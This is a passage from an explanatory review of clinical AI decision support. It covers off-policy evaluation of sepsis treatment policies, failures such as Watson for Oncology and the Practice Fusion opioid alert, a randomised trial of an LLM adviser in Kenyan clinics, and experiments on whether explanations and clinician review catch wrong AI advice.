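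The reply argues convincingly that the replication can't show how the original system behaves, but it is less convincing about the evaluation. A high score is weak evidence for any policy if the same method can rate withholding all treatment above ordinary care. Agreement of just over 5% per decision also leaves very few patients whose whole treatment matches. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was nowhere near ready for use and needed testing on new patients first.

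*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concluded that learning from records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do. A policy close to existing care can be judged on more patients, because more of them were already treated the way it recommends.

### Checking for known dangers

A simpler test is to count how often the software recommends something clearly dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazards for the AI Clinician, such as giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to someone with very low blood pressure. Doctors had made these hazardous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or about 2.2%. The original software recommended them at 20,079. After it was retrained with a 30-point penalty for each hazard, it recommended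 them at 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors.

Doctors may have had good reasons that the records don't show, such as accepting low blood pressure in a patient who was otherwise well. Still, this test is easier to trust than the value estimates in the same paper, because it doesn't require guessing what would have happened to the patient. Those estimates were 0 for the doctors, 99.5 for the original software and 90 for the safer version. If survival still added 100 points and death subtracted 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost everyone survived, which is hard to believe for intensive care patients with sepsis.

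Newer methods of off-policy evaluation can use data from more patients, but they don't remove confounding, in which something like severity affects both the treatment and the outcome. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using records of 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. With a reward based on early deterioration and disability after three months, the software seemed to outperform doctors by 0.0101 points, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0002).

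But disability after three months depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. Rhee trained another model to predict each patient's outcomes from pre-treatment information, and changed the reward to count only the difference from that prediction. The software's advantage fell to 0.0025 points, with a p-value of 0.29. The original result had scored well on a standard check for hidden confounding because that check only covers factors missing from the data, and here the problem was in the reward.

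The shortage of matching patients is also still a problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that, for one learned policy, a test group of 500 patients provided only as much information under importance sampling as a single patient would.

### Watson for Oncology and Practice Fusion

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a commercial product that recommended cancer treatments, failed because of problems that a better value estimate wouldn't have fixed. IBM developed it with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. They trained it largely on invented patients, so it learned their preferences instead of how real patients fared. In July 2018, the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one test case, a man with lung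 cancer was bleeding severely, and the software suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The hospital said this was part of testing and didn't involve a real patient.

Published tests had looked much better. In a 2018 study of 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, Somashekhar and colleagues found that Watson agreed with a panel of specialists 93% of the time. They counted a case as agreement if Watson either recommended the panel's chosen treatment or listed it for consideration. One can tell little from a high agreement rate about how bad the disagreements are, or whether patients lived longer.

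Practice Fusion supplied US medical practices with electronic records software that showed doctors alerts about their patients' care. It took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker, later identified as Purdue Pharma, and let Purdue help design an alert about pain. The alert encouraged doctors to consider treatments that included the kind of long-acting opioids Purdue sold. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

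Shops do something similar when they sell brands a prominent position in search results. This is legal if the shop follows advertising rules, and a customer who buys a sponsored kettle is probably not much worse off. In a clinic, the doctor takes the alert for medical advice and the patient bears the risk. US law also prohibits paying someone to recommend drugs that federal health programmes cover.

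A payment to the software company can distort advice by lowering the treatment threshold. For a treatment with a harm of 4 and a benefit of 1, the threshold is 80%. If the company also gains 3 from each prescription, and still gives the patient's welfare full weight, it has a net gain from recommending the treatment when p × 1 + 3 is greater than (1 − p) × 4, or whenever p is above 20%. Even a model that calculated every probability correctly would give bad advice at that threshold, and the alert would look successful in an A/B test that counted prescriptions.

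### From stored records to a randomised trial

Developers can test a clinical recommender in stages that expose patients to risk gradually. At each stage, they can find problems they missed earlier.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | The software runs on stored records | Known hazards, poor predictions |
| Silent running | It runs on current patients, but nobody treating them sees the output | Late or missing data, poor accuracy at this hospital |
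| Limited use | A few clinicians see the output under close supervision | Confusing screens, advice that people ignore or misread |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which clinicians or patients get it | Whether patients do better |

Skipping the early stages of testing can expose patients to an inaccurate tool. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a sepsis alert from the health records company Epic that was already in wide use when independent researchers tested it. The alert caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its warnings were correct. Running the alert silently at each hospital could have revealed this before any doctor saw a warning.

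Results from real use can also mislead without randomisation. The same review reports on TREWS, another sepsis alert, studied in more than 590,000 hospital visits. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. That is encouraging, but clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have responded fastest to the patients who were easiest to help.

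A chain of primary care clinics in Kenya has taken AI Consult, an adviser based on a language model, through several of these stages. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most patients. The software reads their notes and comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on an earlier version used at 16 clinics in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found that the advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them. They also found actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 cases it ended up in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the software helped remove a risk from the clinician's first draft. These corrections slightly outnumbered the visits with harmful advice, though a single serious error could matter more than several minor corrections.

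Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 clinics in the same chain (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Experts decided which cases counted as failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

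| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a number below 1 favours the software. This is in the opposite direction from the raw percentages, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the software group and 401 to the other. The estimated effect of the software ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

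The trial therefore didn't show that patients benefited, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The team designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. The software used GPT-4o, and newer models now perform better, so a similar trial today could have a different result.

The clinicians' notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the software, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for both. A developer who measured only the quality of the notes would have reported a clear success. Correct antibiotic use did not clearly differ, although spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the language model cost.

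Patients in the trial had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the software. But these events were too rare for the trial to show that the software is as safe as ordinary care. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Clinics that adopt a system like this will have to keep looking for rare harms while they use it.

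## Whether explanations and professional review catch wrong advice

Some wrong recommendations will get through even careful testing, and the last person who can stop them is the nurse, doctor or patient who reads them. The system may show an explanation on the screen, but it can't help a reader who doesn't open it. A study of everyday choices gives some idea of when people open explanations.

In *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations*, Tran, Felfernig and colleagues built three simple recommenders for decisions of increasing importance: a restaurant, a short tour and a place to live for the next couple of years. Each of 553 people, nearly all of them students, used one recommender and rated its suggestion from 1 to 5. They could also click a button for an explanation of the suggestion. The table shows the share who clicked it.

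| Rating of the suggestion | Restaurant | Tour | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (disliked it) | 44% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 53% | 50% | 79% |
| 3 | 58% | 46% | 45% |
| 4 | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 (really liked it) | 64% | 60% | 61% |

People choosing homes, restaurants and tours opened explanations about equally often overall. Those choosing a home opened the explanation most often when they disliked the suggestion, while those choosing restaurants or tours tended to open it when they liked the suggestion, but these patterns were not statistically significant. The team thinks people find a bad suggestion worth investigating when the decision is important, but would rather not spend time on it when the decision is minor.

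Among people who skipped the explanation for a recommended home, the most common reason was that they were satisfied with the suggestion. If the pattern for homes is real, it is less reassuring for a clinic. A tenant knows whether a flat appeals to them, but a dangerous prescription can look sensible, and a doctor who is satisfied with it has little reason to open the explanation.

### Persuading people and helping them refuse

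Tran and colleagues list seven purposes that an explanation can serve. Two of them conflict whenever the recommendation is bad: persuasiveness, which means convincing people to take the recommended item, and effectiveness, which means helping them make good decisions.

Many explanations in consumer recommenders aim to persuade. *Evaluation of the User-centric Explanation Strategies for Interactive Recommenders* (Buzcu, Kuru and colleagues) describes a healthy-food recommender that can compare its suggestion with a similar recipe that suits the user less well. The explanation gives the good points of the suggested recipe and the bad points of the other one. This may be a fair way to encourage someone to eat better, but a doctor who got the same kind of explanation for a drug would not learn about the drug's disadvantages from it.

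Explanations can also make people more confident without making them clearly more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust in the software and confidence in their diagnoses of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but the gain in accuracy was not significant. However, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found a significant gain in accuracy over predictions alone, among 76 participants.

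Average accuracy can hide a loss of safety, however. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right and the software gets 90 right, with no connection between their mistakes. In 27 cases, the doctor is wrong and the software is right (30 × 0.9). In seven, the doctor is right and the software is wrong (70 × 0.1). In this invented example, an explanation makes all advice more convincing:

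| | Advice alone | Advice with a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor adopts right advice | 50% of 27 = 13.5 | 80% of 27 = 21.6 |
| Doctor abandons a right answer | 20% of 7 = 1.4 | 70% of 7 = 4.9 |
| Cases right in the end | 82.1 | 86.7 |

The explanation improves the average, but the doctor now abandons more than three times as many right answers. To test whether explanations help people catch mistakes, researchers therefore have to deliberately show them wrong advice and analyze those cases separately.

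### Planting errors in advice to clinicians

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice, eight with good advice and four with bad advice. The researchers made up the advice, so they knew which recommendations were wrong. One bad recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease linked to high blood pressure, although guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients.

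Some of the advice came without an explanation, and some came with an explanation stating only that the software had used the patient's diagnosis codes. Other advice came with a list of four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. The rest came with experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). Without advice, the clinicians' choices averaged 0.357.

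| Explanation | Average score with good advice | Average score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Bad advice lowered the average score to 0.299, while good advice didn't clearly raise it. The software alone would have scored 0.667, so the clinicians rejected a lot of good advice and still accepted enough bad advice to do worse. The score was lowest when bad advice came with a list of facts from the patient's history. Perhaps the list made the advice look tailored to the patient without showing whether those facts favoured the drug. A rule connects a fact to a drug, so a clinician can check it. However, the differences between the kinds of explanation could be due to chance.

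Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a larger test in which the explanations could reveal the model's fault. They randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read about patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the team had deliberately biased.

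Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. The difference between these two drops was 2.3 points (the published figures are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have prevented some of the loss in accuracy, but most of it remained.

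According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations, which were based on the patients' images, explicitly showed when a biased model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians mostly didn't use this evidence, perhaps because they didn't know how to interpret it.

### Prescribing in intensive care

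Two experiments on sepsis treatment concerned doses rather than diagnoses. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the first, in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and vasopressors for patients shown on a computer screen. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with a list of the inputs that most influenced them.

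The AI advice moved fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour from what doctors prescribed without it. With the explanation added, the average was 85 ml per hour, which is almost no difference. The vasopressor results were similar. The doctors' ratings of the explanations were also unrelated to how closely they followed the advice, so asking users whether an explanation is useful is a poor way to test it. The experiment measured only the advice's influence, and the researchers couldn't say which changes were mistakes because nobody knows the best doses for these patients.

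The second experiment did include clearly wrong advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the physicians chose doses, saw the software's recommended doses and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. Two of the six recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

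Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases where they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have stopped the treatment. The nurse then argued from a script for some of the unsafe doses and changed the physicians' minds only 5% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that professional review can catch wrong advice, at least for gross errors.

The explanations don't seem to have helped physicians much in spotting unsafe recommendations. Usable eye-tracking data from half of the physicians showed that they looked at the recommendation more often when it was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. They probably recognised an absurd dose from their own knowledge, which would be harder if the dose were only moderately wrong.

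The physicians in the simulation also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If real software made 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe, physicians who behaved the same way would stop 83 of the unsafe ones and 2,871 of the safe ones. After a few weeks, they would probably become less strict and might then miss more of the unsafe ones.

### Fluent answers and supporting sources

Language models can produce equally fluent explanations for wrong and right answers. In a trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice for three of the six patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this half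 scored 14 percentage points lower than the other after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

If the whole loss came from the three patients with flawed advice, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the errors did damage even though not every physician used it. Because the comparison group received good advice, the trial doesn't show how either group would have done without AI advice.

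The format of an AI's answer can also affect how accurately doctors diagnose. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities with short reasons, or with a step-by-step argument. The radiologists who saw the argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two groups were not clearly more accurate than the radiologists who worked alone.

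Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch errors. Their results support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but hardly when it is compared with a bare diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases if they saw its reasoning and in 25% to 31% if they saw only its diagnosis. The reasoning helped at least partly because radiologists followed GPT-4 more often when it was right. GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis.

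The ranked list did worst, with radiologists following its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases where that suggestion was wrong. The team suggests that a list of five named options can look complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. Other clinical recommenders could have the same problem, because a ranked list is their most common output.

Other systems cite sources, which lets a reader check a claim without knowing how the model works. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested one such system with 46 physicians in dermatology (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each physician answered 16 questions alone, saw the software's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

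The results look quite different when one separates the cases by whether the physician thought a source supported the software's answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support it | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, software right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, software wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

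Physicians nearly always rejected a wrong answer when its sources didn't seem to support it, but when a source did seem to support it, they usually gave up their own right answer. The second row covers only 48 decisions, and convincing sources weren't randomly assigned to wrong answers, so the questions in that row may have been more confusing to begin with.

### Did explanations reduce the damage?

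In these experiments, explanations didn't reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. The gain in Jabbour and colleagues' study was small and uncertain, the patient facts in Jacobs and colleagues' study may have made things worse, and the step-by-step arguments did about as well as no explanation when the software was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a case where explanations also added little to average accuracy. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and explanations raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

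*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is one apparent exception. It tested 153 primary care physicians with four kinds of AI output: a prediction with a confidence level, a heat map of the image, similar images, and an explanation by a language model. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy with any of the four. But the physicians had to name a skin disease from a photograph, and only 11.5% of their first choices were right without AI, so there were few right answers for wrong advice to change.

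None of these experiments tested a faithful explanation of an interpretable model. Some used made-up advice with made-up explanations. Others used heat maps, lists of important inputs or text from a language model, which don't let the reader follow the model's calculation. Polygrid's diagrams do, but students tested them on flowers. The results are therefore evidence against post hoc explanations, but the proposals of Rudin and of de Lima and colleagues remain largely untested.

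Even a readable model's faithful explanations could fail to help clinicians catch wrong advice. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw signs of the fault and didn't act on them, and the physicians in the simulated ward didn't turn to the explanations when a dose looked wrong. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. A readable model might reduce that tendency if it makes checking easier, and an experiment with planted errors could test this.

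### Too much trust and too little

Expert review protects patients only if the expert is willing to disagree with the software. The clearest measurement of automation bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. In it, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

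| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the software was wrong. The suggestions didn't come from a real product, and users would probably soon stop trusting software that made this many mistakes.

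The usual problem with drug alerts is that doctors trust them too little. They overrode between 46% and 96% of older rule-based alerts. This is partly because dangerous errors are rare, so even a system that catches most of them can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 50 of 10,000 prescriptions contain a dangerous error, and a system catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950, or about 498. Only about one in 12 of the 543 alerts doctors see would be correct.

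A doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 92% of the time. About 42% of doctors would see ten false alarms before their first true one, and 18% would see 20. With each false alarm, they learn to see alerts as a waste of time, and the true one looks the same on the screen as the false ones. Most of the overridden alerts in this example should be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. But if doctors come to dismiss 90% of alerts regardless of content, they act on only four or five of the 45 true ones.

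A less sensitive system could prevent more errors. Suppose it catches only 30 of the 50 errors but flags just 0.5% of the safe prescriptions, or about 50, so 30 of its 80 alerts are correct. If doctors take these alerts seriously and act on 70% of the correct ones, they stop 21 errors. The acceptance rates are guesses, but the two machine-learning systems described earlier are consistent with this, since they rarely interrupted doctors and doctors accepted roughly half of their alerts.

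People judge each new output by the software's record, which can lead them to trust it too much or too little. They stop checking a recommender that is usually right and stop reading alerts that are usually wrong.

Trials of older decision support show that clinicians act on computer advice often enough to change care. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, a review of 55 randomised trials up to 2010, found that care improved in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it. Patients' results improved in only 11 of 36 trials, and the results measured were mostly indirect ones rather than major events. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management*, a companion review, found that care improved in 22 of 35 studies, including nine of the 11 that tested alerts or reminders for managing patients.

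In a larger 2020 meta-analysis, Kwan and colleagues also found that decision support improved care modestly on average, with effects that varied widely between trials. These results support using such systems, but they measure the combined effect of the software and its users, so they don't show how many wrong recommendations the users caught. A system that prompts many useful actions can still cause occasional harm that nobody notices.

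### When the patient is the only reviewer

A health chatbot gives advice directly to people who may lack the medical knowledge to check it. Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public, who judged from photographs whether moles were melanoma or harmless. Everyone saw 12 images, and the software was right about ten of them. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

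| What people saw | When the AI was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the software was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. People seem to have followed the software more closely without becoming better at judging it. In one case, the software misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the language model's explanation supported the error by citing the mole's mismatched halves.

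The value of such an explanation depends on how often the software is right and how serious its errors are. Compared with a plain prediction, the language model's text added 4.8 points when the software was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. If gains and losses count equally, the text is better whenever the software is right more than 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). If losing a right answer to bad advice matters five times as much as gaining one, the threshold rises to 87%, above the 83% accuracy in the experiment. A product team that looked only at average accuracy would choose the text under either weighting.

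The people who most needed help were also more easily misled by wrong advice. Xu and colleagues identified a group of participants who were right only when the software was right. Without AI, this group had been 65.8% accurate, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a language model's explanations also made people more confident in their wrong answers.

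In real use, patients also supply the information, and they may leave out something important or steer the conversation. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) found that language models gave less valid answers to very short, uninformative questions. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* used 1,273 medical exam questions to simulate patients with biased thinking. An ordinary conversation changed the models' accuracy by at most six percentage points, but all six models became markedly less accurate with the biased patients. A high score on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will advise real patients well.

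Many patients later see a doctor, who may be able to correct the chatbot's advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* points out that the doctor must then both find the right diagnosis and talk the patient out of the wrong one. A patient whom the chatbot has wrongly reassured may never make an appointment.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it and did little better than chance. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, although notes don't record everything that influences a decision.

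### Better ways to review

Most of the experiments tested a weak form of professional review, in which one person saw the software's answer and decided whether to accept it, so these failures don't mean that review is useless. Hospitals could organise it differently, and there is some evidence on three ways to do so.

The simplest safeguard is to make clinicians commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tried both orders. Final accuracy was about the same, but seeing the AI's answer first usually increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, with a language model's explanation. This figure is very uncertain because the study split 153 physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, leaving only about 19 in each group.

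Some research supports the opposite order. Spitzer and colleagues cite work in which suggestions improved diagnoses when physicians saw them before forming a first idea, but made little difference afterwards. Zewe describes a compromise in which the user makes a diagnosis first and the software then suggests other conditions to consider. Answering first isn't enough protection against wrong advice, though. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all did so, and when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they still abandoned their own right one in 15 of 23 cases.

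A second reviewer can help if the two people judge separately. If each misses a fifth of wrong recommendations, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4%. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer knows the first approved the recommendation, or if both read the same persuasive explanation. In the simulated ward, junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations themselves, or 94% counting requests for help. A hospital would need enough senior staff to answer these requests, many of which would concern safe advice.

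The software could also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes say "You should not rely heavily on this answer". None of the experiments above compared a system that abstains with one that always answers, but Chanda and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate. Three physicians each judged whether the sources supported the software's answers to 192 questions, and the majority decided each case.

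| | Questions | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one source supported the answer | 154 | 143 | 11 |
| No source did | 38 | 25 | 13 |

Withholding the 38 unsupported answers would have removed more than half of the software's mistakes and raised the accuracy of the answers it gave from 87.5% to 92.9%, but it would also have removed 25 right answers. Real software would have to judge the sources itself, perhaps less well than the three physicians did. The 11 remaining mistakes would also be the hardest to catch, because each had a source that seemed to support it, and physicians who thought they saw such support kept their own right answer only about a third of the time.
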